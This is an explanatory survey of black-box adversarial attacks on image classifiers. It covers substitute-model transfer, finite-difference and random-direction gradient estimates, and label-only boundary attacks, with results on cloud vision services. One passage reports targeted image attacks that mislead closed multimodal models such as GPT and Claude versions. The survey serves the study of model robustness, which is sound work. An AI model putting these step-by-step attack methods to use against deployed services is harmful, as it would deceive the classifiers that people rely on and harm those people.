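An ε of 0.3 changes an MNIST image enough that anyone who saw it would notice. A black background pixel can rise to 0.3, which is dark grey, and a white stroke pixel can fall to 0.7. The digit is still legible because stroke and background differ by at least 0.4, but the image looks dirty.

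Papernot and colleagues say that a change of this size doesn't affect human recognition, although they report no trial with human readers. For digits the claim is believable. It would matter more if a person were checking the images for tampering as well as reading them. When a service processes scans automatically, there might be nobody looking at them.

The attack's success depends heavily on ε, the maximum change allowed to each pixel. The local digit network misread 22.35% of the altered images at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. The 85.22% figure means little, because changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, and the 22.35% figure is far below the headline results. MetaMind's model seems to have been easier to fool, since it misread 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, also at ε = 0.25.

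Papernot and colleagues also tried a method that changes a few pixels a lot. For a chosen class t, it ranks each pixel i by a saliency value:

S(x, t)[i] = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

A pixel's ranking value is zero unless brightening the pixel raises the substitute's output for class t and lowers the combined output for all other classes. The attacker then changes the highest-ranked pixels. Changing 7.14% of an MNIST image (56 pixels) fooled the local target 14.70% of the time on average across the substitutes, and changing 28.57% (224 pixels) fooled it 55.53% of the time. These pixels changed by the full range from black to white. Reducing the change to 0.7 of that range roughly halved the success rate. For the same total change, neither method was clearly better than the other.

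### Any wrong answer counts

All the headline rates are for untargeted attacks, which are enough to disrupt a service. But a forger who wants a 1 on a cheque to be read as a 9 needs a particular error. As ε grew, the MetaMind model classified most images as 4 or 8, whatever digit they had started as, so an attacker would have had little control over the result.

Targeted attacks through another model are much harder than untargeted ones. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on MNIST at ε = 0.3, using one local network to generate the examples and three others as targets. With a single step of the fast gradient sign method, 49.5% to 76.3% of the examples produced a wrong digit, but only 14.0% to 18.3% produced the digit the researchers had chosen. They trained the source network on the full MNIST training set,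 so these results don't cover substitutes trained by queries, which would have less to learn from.

Another group reran the query-based attack with publicly available code, as a comparison for its own method. It gave the target and the substitute the same architecture and started from 150 MNIST test images. At ε = 0.4, the examples changed the target's answer in only 40.6% of untargeted attempts and produced the chosen digit in 7.48% of targeted ones. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully, so the rerun may understate what the attack can do. Still, the untargeted rate was less than half the rate on MetaMind, despite a larger change to each pixel, which suggests that the success rates on the three cloud platforms depended on the particular models those platforms trained.

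### The missing comparison with random noise

Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 might make a fragile model fail whatever the direction of the changes. Adding random noise of the same size and counting the errors would test this. Papernot and colleagues used random noise to pick training points but report no attack that used it, so we can't tell from their results alone how many of the errors were due to the substitute.

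Bhagoji and colleagues ran the check on four of their own digit-recognition networks by randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.3. Three convolutional networks, all more than 99% accurate on clean digits, misclassified between 4.1% and 8.5% of the noisy images. The fourth, which had no convolutional layers and an accuracy of 97.2%, misclassified 38.5%. Noise alone is therefore very unlikely to explain an 84% error rate on a deep network like MetaMind's, but it could explain a good part of the errors on a simpler model.

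A cruder attack needs no model and no queries. The attacker computes the average image of each digit, finds the other digit whose average is closest, and moves every pixel by 0.3 in the direction of that average. This fooled the convolutional networks 20.2%, 44.8% and 81.5% of the time, and the network without convolutional layers 97.1% of the time. Single-step examples from another model fooled that last network less often, 76.3% of the time.

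This comparison weakens the Amazon result in particular. Amazon's logistic regression was simpler and less accurate than any of the four models. An attacker with labelled digits could perhaps have come close to 96% by shifting images towards the average of another digit, without training a model or sending any queries. Papernot and colleagues didn't test this on Amazon or Google. The MetaMind result is stronger evidence for the substitute method, although shifting images towards the averages fooled one of the convolutional networks 81.5% of the time.

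### Doing without the starting images

Later researchers have mostly tried to remove the need for real images. Some early successors to Papernot and colleagues sent the target public images unrelated to its task and trained the substitute on the outputs. Data-free attacks replace real images with those made by a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes these attacks as two tasks, making the data and training the substitute.

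The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the substitute and the target disagree, and trains the substitute to match the target on those images. As the substitute improves, the generator keeps finding images that it still gets wrong, whereas Jacobian-based augmentation uses one fixed formula to find them. But training the generator by ordinary backpropagation requires gradients through the target, which the attacker doesn't have.

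One solution is to train several substitutes and use the generator to search for images on which they disagree. The attacker has full access to the substitutes, so they can calculate every gradient, and they need the target only to label the resulting images.

As the generator changes, so does the data the substitute learns from, which can make the substitute's accuracy unstable. An attacker with no real images has no test set on which to notice a drop. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* addresses the instability with meta-learning, training the generator to keep features that are useful throughout the attack while adapting quickly to the current substitute. Its substitutes' accuracy reportedly stayed highly stable.

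Not all early data-free methods worked with labels alone. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) assumes the same restricted access as Papernot and colleagues, and adds a limit on queries. It creates its training images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. It cites earlier work including DaST, a data-free method for training substitutes that Zhou, Wu and colleagues published in 2020, and a 2022 method by Sanyal for label-only access.

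Attacks that use no starting images tend to need more queries. The generator begins with random output, and each attempt to find what the target responds to uses a query. The substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained on random noise failed because they lacked this information. Several recent papers therefore emphasize query efficiency, including Yang, Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper on DualCOS.

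Data-free methods are rarely worth the trade-off for handwritten digits, since anyone can draw a hundred of them in a few minutes. Images of road signs are not much harder to get, because the signs stand in public and the GTSRB dataset is free to download. These methods are more useful against models whose inputs an outsider can't easily obtain, such as a company's internal forms.

Other attackers use the substitute's gradients to choose which changes to try, then query the hosted model to see which of them work. Because they don't rely on the substitute's adversarial examples transferring, a poor substitute means they need more queries but doesn't by itself make the attack fail.

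## Attacks that send no queries to the target

The attacker trains a substitute model on their own labelled images, or downloads a ready-made one, and makes an adversarial example for it. They send nothing to the target until this example is finished, so the provider has no earlier queries to count, charge for or search for signs of an attack. The attacker can also attack a model whose outputs they can't see, such as a cheque reader inside a bank.

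Sending no queries has a drawback, because the attacker gets no feedback from the target. When Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes by querying the target, its labels corrected the substitute in every round. Without queries, the attacker has to hope that the separately trained substitute is similar enough to the target for adversarial examples that fool the substitute to fool the target too.

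### Why an example made for one model fools another

Two accurate models trained on similar data give most ordinary images the same label, so their class boundaries lie in roughly the same places. Hosseini and colleagues describe an adversarial example made for a substitute as a noisy version of one made for the target. Classifiers usually give a slightly noisy image the same label as the clean one. If that also holds for adversarial images, an example made for the substitute will often fool the target too.

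Gradients give a more exact account. For a small change δ to an image x, the target's loss L_T is roughly

L_T(x + δ) ≈ L_T(x) + ∇L_T(x) · δ.

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know ∇L_T, so they take a small step along the substitute's gradient instead, δ = η∇L_S(x), where η is a small positive number. The target's loss then changes by about

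η ∇L_T(x) · ∇L_S(x).

To first order, the attack raises the target's loss if the inner product of the substitute's gradient and the target's gradient is positive. The substitute's gradient can be quite inaccurate, as long as it points less than 90 degrees away from the target's.

The size of the effect depends on the angle θ between the gradients. If the step has length r (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), the target's loss rises by about

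r · ‖∇L_T(x)‖ · cos θ,

where ‖∇L_T(x)‖ is the length of the target's gradient. With 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√784 = 0.036, positive or negative. A substitute with a cosine of 0.2 would achieve only a fifth of what the target's own gradient could, but more than five times the typical effect of a random step.

A positive inner product between the target's and substitute's gradients does not guarantee that the fast gradient sign method will raise the target's loss, because the method uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels, the target's gradient is (1, −2) and the substitute's is (5, 1). The inner product is 5 − 2 = 3, but the method brightens both pixels by ε and changes the target's loss by ε(1 − 2) = −ε. Such reversals are less likely when hundreds of pixels contribute. Even when the loss rises, the label changes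 only if the image crosses one of the target's decision boundaries.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that transfer depends on how closely the substitute's gradient aligns with the target's and on how large the target's gradient is. It also reports that examples transfer better from strongly regularised substitutes, whose training penalises complicated solutions. These substitutes depend less on the particular images in their training set, so their gradients should have fewer features that other models don't share.

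Researchers can directly check the finding about gradient size only on models they control. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) confirmed it on local targets, but the cloud services in the study didn't provide gradients.

Gradients probably align because models learn some of the same features, such as the stroke that closes the top of a 9. Training on adversarial examples pushes a model towards features that small changes can't erase. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared a substitute trained this way with an ordinary one of the same design. With one standard attack, 46.0% of the examples made on the adversarially trained substitute caused four other networks to give the chosen wrong answer, compared with 38.6% of those made on the ordinary one. This result fits the shared-feature explanation but doesn't rule out others.

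### Substitutes trained on a hundred digits

Hosseini and colleagues attacked models they had trained on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms, and several deep networks of their own, without sending the targets any queries. They trained a substitute model for digits on only 100 labelled images and used another 50 to check its progress. For traffic signs, they trained the substitute on 150 images, three or four for each of the 43 signs, and used another 100 to check its progress.

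The attacker had a big advantage because all the images came from MNIST and GTSRB, the datasets that also supplied the targets' training images.

The main results come from a method that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It works out how much the loss would rise, by the linear approximation, if each pixel moved all the way to white or black:

gain_i = (∇ℓ)_i · (X′_i − X_i).

Here X_i is the pixel's current value, and X′_i is 1 if the loss rises as the pixel brightens and 0 otherwise. The attacker changes the pixels with the largest gains. For a targeted attack, they change one pixel at a time and recalculate the gradient after each change. Only examples that fooled the substitute were tested on the target, so transfer rates exclude attempts that failed on the substitute.

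Hosseini and colleagues show the transfer rates for the cloud models in a graph and give exact figures only for their own deep digit network. That network classified 66% of the targeted examples as the chosen digit when the attacker could change 10% of the pixels, and 78% when the limit was 20%. Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with the 55.53% that Papernot and colleagues achieved by changing 28.57% of the pixels. But the networks and the rules for choosing pixels also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that substitutes work better when built without queries. In Hosseini and colleagues' own experiments, attacks that could query the target were always more successful.

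A limit of 20% is also generous, because it allows changes to 157 pixels, about as many as a typical MNIST digit covers. An attacker who can turn that many pixels from black to white can draw parts of another digit, so a person might misread the image too. Hosseini and colleagues report no test with human readers.

Transfer was generally more successful on digits than on signs. The Amazon sign model was relatively hard to fool, especially in targeted attacks, and it was also less accurate than Microsoft's on unaltered signs (72.81% against 85.76%). Hosseini and colleagues suggest that when a model performs poorly on clean signs, it is also difficult to make it predict a particular wrong sign. This makes sense if the attack works through shared features. A substitute may have learned what makes a sign look like a yield sign, but adding those features has little effect on a model that never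 learned them.

The explanation is less convincing for untargeted attacks, because a model that already makes many mistakes should be easy to push into making another. Amazon's digit model was also less accurate than Microsoft's, yet Hosseini and colleagues report no similar difficulty with it. The low transfer rate does not show that the traffic-sign model is secure, since it misreads so many ordinary signs.

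### Four commercial image services

Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud, which are ready-made services whose training data outsiders don't have. They combined different substitutes with nine attack methods to give 180 settings, and applied each to 200 photographs. The main task was to recognise objects from ten classes in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

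Digits would have been a poor choice for this test. Rekognition labelled an image of the digit zero "Text" with 97.2% confidence, and "Number" and "Symbol" with 96.5% each, but not "zero". For a photograph of a baseball, it returned "Sports", "Sphere" and then "Baseball". It is hard to define a mistake when the service returns several reasonable labels at once and they don't match the classes of the attacker's substitute model.

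Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels each service used for each of the ten classes. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% on Google and Amazon and below 10% on Alibaba and Baidu. An altered image counted as misclassified if no label for its true class remained, and as matched if a label for the class the substitute model wrongly predicted appeared. An image could be matched without being misclassified, because a service could return both the right and wrong labels.

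Averaged over the settings that used ResNet substitutes, a common family of image networks, the attacks did poorly:

| Service | Misclassified | Matched the substitute's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The mean across the four services is 14% for misclassification and under 7% for matching. A second task, classifying faces as male or female, had average error rates of 2.8% to 11.7% on the three services that offered it. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because the results depend on the chosen classes and the hand-made label lists.

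These averages describe an attacker who picks a method at random. The choice of method mattered a great deal, and the fast gradient sign method was among the best. Mao and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate the separate effect of each choice. Adding its estimates for this method and for VGG-16, a 16-layer network that was the best substitute from another family, gives much higher rates than the averages.

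They also tried an attack without gradients, which moved every colour value up or down by 0.1 at random. It tested up to 1,000 such patterns and stopped early if one fooled the substitute.

| Service | Misclassified, gradient sign method with VGG-16 (estimate) | Misclassified, random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 45% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 42% | 36.7% |
| Alibaba | 30% | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 29% | 16.5% |

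The comparison is rough because the regression assumes that the effects are additive. Still, the gradient seems to have added only five or six points on three of the services and about 12 on Amazon. Much of the apparent transfer may have been due to heavy noise, and the same doubt applies to the early attacks on Amazon's digit model.

The overall length of the change predicted success better than the largest change to any one value. Its correlation with the misclassification rate exceeded 0.8, while the correlation for the largest change was at most 0.41. The fast gradient sign method moves almost every value by the full ε, which makes the change about as long as that limit allows. Methods that search for the smallest change did badly. They stop just beyond the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie a little further on.

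Mao and colleagues also found that attacks that take many gradient steps transferred less well than single-step attacks. They suspect that the repeated steps exploit details specific to the substitute model.

It is hard to tell from Mao and colleagues' results what makes a good substitute. Pretraining one on all of ImageNet made it roughly 5% more accurate, but lowered the misclassification rate by about two points and raised the matching rate by the same amount. VGG-16 beat the versions with 11, 13 and 19 layers by about eight points, although *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* had suggested that simpler substitutes are better. The most complex substitute in that 2018 work was a two-layer network, which reached only about 15% accuracy on Mao and colleagues' object task.

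### Stronger attacks on labelling services

Later attacks have tried to keep the power of repeated steps without tailoring the example so closely to the substitute. An ordinary repeated attack may climb to a sharp peak in the substitute's loss, where the loss falls quickly with any small change. Another model's peak is likely to be somewhere else, so the attacker would do better on a broad plateau, where the loss stays high even if the loss surface shifts a little.

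Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, look for such plateaus by averaging gradients at nearby points. They choose each point with the rule

x̂_i = x_{t−1} + |p| · sign(g_{i−1}),

where x_{t−1} is the current image, |p| is a list of random step sizes and g_{i−1} is the gradient at the previous point. The attack averages 20 such gradients, combines the average with the direction of earlier steps, and moves each colour value by a tenth of ε. It does this ten times. That takes 200 gradient calculations for each image, all on the attacker's own computer.

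With a ResNet substitute, the method fooled eight other local networks 79.9% of the time on average, compared with 63.7% when the nearby points were purely random. Its changes were about the same size overall as those of other recent attacks, so heavier noise can't explain its lead over them.

Niu and colleagues then tested the general labelling services of four Chinese providers, with ε = 16/255, or about 0.06. The table shows the share of images that each service still labelled correctly. The older attack, from 2018, is an iterative gradient method with momentum.

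| Service | Unaltered | 2018 attack | 2025 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44.8% | 15.7% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Average | 60.28% | 31.05% | 15.55% |

The services mislabelled about 84% of the images under the strongest attack, but they had already mislabelled about 40% before it. The drop in correct answers from 60.28% to 15.55%, a loss of roughly three-quarters, is a fairer measure. Some of the original errors may be due to mismatched labels, since a strict scorer would mark a service wrong for calling a baseball "sports".

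These results are much better for the attacker than Mao and colleagues' averages, even though the changes to each colour value were smaller than in the random-pattern test. Better attack methods are probably part of the reason, but the two studies also used different photographs and scoring rules, which may account for some of the difference.

Some of these comparisons use too few images to establish much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, attacked Baidu's service with 60 images. They counted successes in two ways, first when the top label was wrong and then, more strictly, when the right label was missing from the top five. Their method beat the others by at least five percentage points on both counts, but five points is only three of the 60 images.

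### Why a chosen wrong answer is harder

A targeted attack has to raise the score of one particular class above all the others. Under the first-order condition, changes that make the image look more like that class and less like its original class must have similar effects on both models.

Targeted examples can transfer far less often than untargeted ones. Niu and colleagues' untargeted examples succeeded 79.9% of the time on the eight local networks, but their targeted examples succeeded 8.5% of the time. The 2018 attack produced the chosen class in 98.1% of attempts on the substitute, but in at most 0.2% on any other network.

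Zeng and colleagues attribute many of these failures to which regions of an image models use to recognise an object. An untargeted attack is meant to hide an object that is in the photograph, and different models tend to recognise that object from the same regions. A targeted attack has to imitate an object that is absent, so it adds faint traces of that object in the regions the substitute uses, and another model may use different ones.

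Zeng and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most to the target class. With an ordinary attack on a substitute model, VGG-16, the substitute's regions covered only 25% to 38% of those that three other networks relied on. Their own attack therefore tries to add features of the target class to many parts of the image at once. It divides the image into 16 blocks and, at each step, picks nine at random, pads each to full size, and pushes all nine and the whole image towards the target class. This raised coverage to between 50% and 65%.

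Researchers tested two existing attacks on Google Cloud Vision with 100 images, then added their own scheme to each. The success rate rose from 6% to 11% for the weaker attack and from 26% to 47% for the stronger one. With the same substitute model, the stronger combination succeeded 71.2% of the time on four local networks, so the commercial service was much harder to attack.

Even the 47% depends on a lenient definition of success. An attack succeeded if the target label appeared anywhere in Google's list of labels, and labels with similar meanings counted as the same. The correct label could still be on the list, perhaps even at the top. An attack that only added a second, less likely answer would not change the output of a digit reader that returns a single class.

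Recognizing ten digits is also simpler than recognizing a thousand kinds of object, but Bhagoji and colleagues found a wide gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on MNIST too. Hosseini and colleagues got their 66% with a different kind of attack, which could turn selected pixels fully black or white.

### Closed multimodal models

Niu and colleagues also sent altered photographs to five multimodal models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using a combination of three ordinary image networks as the substitute. Average accuracy fell from 79.18% to 47.54%, a loss of about 40% of the correct answers, which is a smaller share than the labelling services lost. GPT-4o fell from 77.1% to 43.1%, and the Claude Sonnet model in the test fell from 68.3% to 40.0%.

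Much of the work in 2026 has been on targeted attacks that alter a photograph to make the model describe a different picture, rather than to make it output a chosen class label. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) changes the photograph so that its internal features in the substitute model, both overall and in local regions, are closer to those of the target picture. It succeeded in 69.20% of attempts on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7.

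*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports tests of an attack on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack had an average success rate of 66.7% over 1,000 image pairs per model, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier method. On the Luna version of GPT-5.6, the rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%.

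These rates are higher than the 8.5% for targeted attacks on ordinary classifiers, but they measure something different. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) measures success by having each model describe the altered image and scoring the description for similarity to the target. At a strict threshold of 0.9, four older attacks had a 0% success rate on all six standard models tested. Their average similarity was no higher than 0.06, so they would probably have done badly at a looser threshold too.

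The threshold matters more for stronger attacks. The October paper reports an average similarity of 54.2% and a success rate of 66.7%. If every success had needed a similarity of 0.9, the average would have been at least 60%. If the paper defines success by the same kind of score, some of its successes must have scored below 0.9, so its threshold must have been lower.

Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. Claude 4.7 was fooled more often than Claude 4.6, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that GPT-5 series models were more robust than GPT-4.1 series models when judging whether a photograph matched its caption after an attack had altered both.

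Someone using a multimodal model to read a digit would ask a narrower question than any of these. A description can count as similar to the target even if it gets several details wrong, but a forger who needs the model to read a 9 fails if it reads any other digit.

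## Searching for errors by repeated queries

An attacker who can query the hosted model can test every candidate adversarial example on it, so they don't have to rely on transfer. In a query attack, the attacker makes small changes to an image, sends it to the model, and uses the output to decide what to change next.

A query attack normally has to start its search over for each new image, whereas a substitute model, once trained, can be used to attack any number of images.

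### Measuring the slope one pixel at a time

If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can measure how each pixel affects them. Let F(x) be the score of interest for image x, such as the confidence that a handwritten 1 is a 9. The attacker brightens pixel i by a small amount h and compares the two answers:

∂F/∂x_i ≈ [F(x + h·e_i) − F(x)] / h,

where e_i is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the confidence in "9" rises from 0.0200 to 0.0203 when one pixel brightens by 0.01. The slope at that pixel is then about 0.03.

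This is a one-sided finite difference. A full gradient for a 28 by 28 digit takes 785 queries, one for each of the 784 pixels and one for the unaltered image. A 32 by 32 colour sign takes 3,073. Two-sided differences, which compare a brighter and a darker version of each pixel, are more accurate but take 1,568 queries for the digit and 6,144 for the sign. The attacker also has to choose h carefully, because if it is too small, a service that rounds its scores returns the same number twice, and if it is too large, the result is no longer a good estimate of the slope.

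An attacker can use the estimated gradient directly in the fast gradient sign method. If the service reveals exact scores, an outsider could run nearly the same attack as someone who has the weights, using 785 queries per digit. In that case, hiding the gradient does little to protect models that classify small images.

According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), one two-sided gradient takes 536,406 queries for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, and an attack needs many gradients. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues had reduced the number of queries in 2017 by updating the image a few pixels at a time. Their method worked on MNIST digits, for both targeted and untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks on large photographs still took millions of queries. Bhagoji and colleagues changed random groups of pixels together,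 which needs fewer queries but hides cases where pixels in the same group need to change in opposite directions.

### The random-direction estimate

Ilyas and colleagues change all the pixels at once. They add faint random noise to the image, subtract the same noise from another copy, and compare the scores. With m noise patterns u₁ to u_m, the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] · u_i.

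Each noise pattern u_i has one random number per pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Each pattern counts towards the estimate in proportion to the score with the noise added minus the score with it subtracted, so it counts with a negative sign if adding the noise gives the lower score.

This works because the score changes almost linearly when σ is small. The difference in the brackets is then about 2σ(∇F · u_i), so each term of the average is about (∇F · u_i)u_i. The component of u_i along the gradient appears twice in this product, so its contribution is never negative. The components at right angles to the gradient contribute positive and negative values equally often, so over many patterns they cancel and leave ∇F.

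With few patterns, the errors in the gradient estimate cancel only partly. For m patterns in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(m / (m + d − 1)). With 25 patterns, which take 50 queries, the cosine is 0.18 for a digit, about five times the 0.036 typical of a random direction. It falls to 0.09 for a colour sign and 0.01 for a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

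A cosine of 0.01 sounds useless, but the attacker takes many small steps and draws new noise for each. The useful part of each step adds up, and much of the rest averages out. For a targeted attack, where F is the confidence in the chosen class, each step is

x_t = Π(x_{t−1} + η · sign(ĝ)),

where η is the step size and Π pulls any pixel that has moved too far back to within ε of its original value. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy images for each estimate and a step size of 0.01.

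They tested the method on a locally run network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At ε = 0.05, the method made the network assign a randomly chosen wrong class to 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives a mean of 24,780 for what appears to be the same experiment, so a minority of images must have taken far more queries than the rest.

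The earlier version also includes a test on CIFAR-10 that is more relevant to traffic signs. CIFAR-10 is a public set of colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, so its images contain as many numbers as the sign images that Papernot and colleagues used. The attack produced the chosen class 99.6% of the time at ε = 0.05, after a mean of 4,910 queries. An attack on a sign model that returns all its scores could plausibly take a number of queries of the same order of magnitude, but the test didn't measure this. Its network classified only 80.5% of unaltered images correctly, and a better model might be harder to fool.

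### Trying changes and keeping those that help

Some attacks don't use a gradient. The simplest picks a change at random, sends the altered image to the model, keeps the change if the confidence in the correct class falls, and tries the opposite change if it doesn't. The attacker can improve on this by choosing better changes to try.

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) works through the image pixel by pixel. At each pixel it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour values by ε, and keeps the best one if it brings the model closer to an error. The gradient of a substitute model sets the order of the pixels. One pass over a 32 by 32 colour image takes at most 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries. A grey digit has only two candidates per pixel, so a pass would take 1,568.

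On CIFAR-10, the attack rarely needed the whole pass. It made a local network misclassify all 1,000 test images after an average of 1,997 queries, changing each colour value by at most 4/255 (about 0.016). Visiting the pixels in random order took 2,220 queries, so the substitute saved only about a tenth of them. On photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the same attack succeeded 60.0% of the time within 20,000 queries. The small size of digit and sign images therefore helps the attacker a good deal. However, attacks on MNIST models usually need a much larger ε than 0.016, so the exact query counts are a poor guide to attacks on digit models.

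Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, reduce the number of things to try. They build each change from smooth waves of light and dark across the picture, because earlier work had found that adversarial changes tend to be smooth. For one common network, this replaced the 150,528 colour values of a photograph with 1,500 wave heights. At each step, the attack lowers each height by a fixed amount, raises it or leaves it alone. It favours whichever choice has worked best so far, scored by

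(steps that helped) / (steps that helped + steps that didn't).

With a limit of 2,000 queries and ε = 0.05, this untargeted attack fooled that network on 96.6% of images, compared with 68.7% for the random-direction estimate. The idea is less useful for digit images, because their 784 pixels are already fewer than 1,500 wave heights.

### Following the boundary when the service returns only a label

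Without scores, the finite differences are all zero unless the image is close to the boundary between two classes. Label-only attacks therefore begin by finding the boundary.

The attacker starts with an image that the target already puts in a wrong class. To have a 1 read as a 9, the attacker could start from a genuine 9. Call the original image x and the starting image x′, and consider the blends between them:

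x + α(x′ − x), with α between 0 and 1.

The blend is the image of the 1 at α = 0 and the image of the 9 at α = 1. The attacker first sends the halfway blend, α = 0.5. If the model classifies it as a 9, the attacker next tries α = 0.25, and otherwise α = 0.75. Each query in this bisection halves the interval that contains a boundary, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the distance between the two images.

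The blend at the boundary still looks like a mixture of two digits, so the attacker has to move along the boundary to a point closer to the original 1. Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) does this by trial and error. It takes a small random step along the boundary, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the new image only if the target still mislabels it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its efficiency as extremely low, because nothing guides the random steps.

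HopSkipJump, from Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), estimates which way the boundary faces. From a point x_b on the boundary, the attacker sends B noisy copies and computes

v = (1/B) · Σ φ_i · u_i,

where u_i is again a random pattern. φ_i is +1 if the copy gets the wrong label that the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't. The average v points roughly straight into the wrong class. The attacker moves a little way in that direction, then bisects along the line back to the original image. This gives a new boundary point, usually closer to the original, and the attacker repeats the process from there.

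Labels are informative at the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat and a digit image lies exactly on it, the labels of 100 noisy copies give a direction whose cosine with the true one is about 0.27. Scores for the same copies, plus one for the image itself, would give about 0.34. The label-only attacker loses only about a fifth of the accuracy, but must keep using queries for bisection to stay at the boundary.

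The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needs more queries. To measure how firmly an image sits in the target class, it sends 50 noisy copies and counts how many keep the label. This count replaces the missing score in the random-direction estimate of the gradient. Each estimate needs 50 such counts, or 2,500 queries. Without the counting, the same attack works on services that show a score only for the top label. In both cases, the attacker starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original image.

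| What the service returns | Chosen class produced | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

These are all targeted attacks on photographs at ε = 0.05, and the label-only row covers 100 images instead of 1,000. At 10 queries a second, 2.7 million queries for one image would take more than three days. The 200-fold difference in queries reflects the counting method as much as the lack of scores, so it does not measure the effect of hiding the scores alone.

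Later label-only methods simplify the search by changing every pixel by the same amount and choosing only whether to brighten or darken it. RayS starts by brightening the whole picture. It then tries reversing the direction of change for half of the pixels, then for quarters, eighths and so on, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. For 784 pixels, it reaches single pixels after ten rounds of halving. ADBA, a successor, compares two candidate directions at a time to avoid computing the exact distance to the boundary for each.

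Trying sign patterns at random is impractical. For a 32 by 32 colour image, Liu and colleagues derive a bound of roughly 15 trillion random patterns for an even chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1. (The paper prints the number as 1.5^13, evidently meaning 1.5 × 10^13.) The bound is loose, but a direct calculation still gives tens of millions, which is far too many. If the model returns scores, an attacker would need about 31 random directions and 62 queries to reach the same cosine.

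Liu and colleagues keep the halving idea but choose a better starting pattern. They draw it from the frequencies present in the clean image, which requires no queries, and then split it along its light and dark regions instead of into equal parts. An equal split can put pixels that should brighten in the same block as pixels that should darken, so reversing the block achieves little. On both commercial services and local models, they report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when the attacker has few queries.

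### Google Cloud Vision

Google's general labelling service returns up to about ten labels for a picture, with scores that don't add up to 1, and Google keeps the full list of labels private. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of skiers, which Google labelled "skiing" and "ski" among other things, and tried to get it labelled "dog". They started with a photograph of a dog and changed it to look more like the skiing photograph while keeping "dog" among Google's labels. The final image looked like the skiers to a person and differed from the skiing photograph by at most 0.1 at any colour value. Google's top label for it was "Dog", with a score of 91%.

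Getting a chosen label to the top of the list is the hardest goal in any of the tests on commercial services. But Ilyas and colleagues show this for only one picture, and they don't report how many queries it took or how often the method fails on Google. The 2017 version adds an untargeted example, also at 0.1, in which they lowered the highest score among labels similar in meaning to "gun" for a photograph of a rifle.

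Li and colleagues attacked 50 photographs and counted a success when the three labels that Google had originally ranked highest were all gone. With changes of at most 16/255 (about 0.06), they succeeded on 84% of the photographs, using 314 queries on average. After the attack, Google no longer gave a picture of a panda any panda labels, and its remaining labels described other details in the picture.

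The average of 314 queries covers only the successful attacks. Li and colleagues warn that such an average makes a method that fails on hard images look better than it is, and for their local tests they also report averages that include the failures. If each of the eight failed attempts on Google used 2,000 queries, the limit in the local tests, the average over all 50 photographs would be 584.

### Using queries to choose among substitutes

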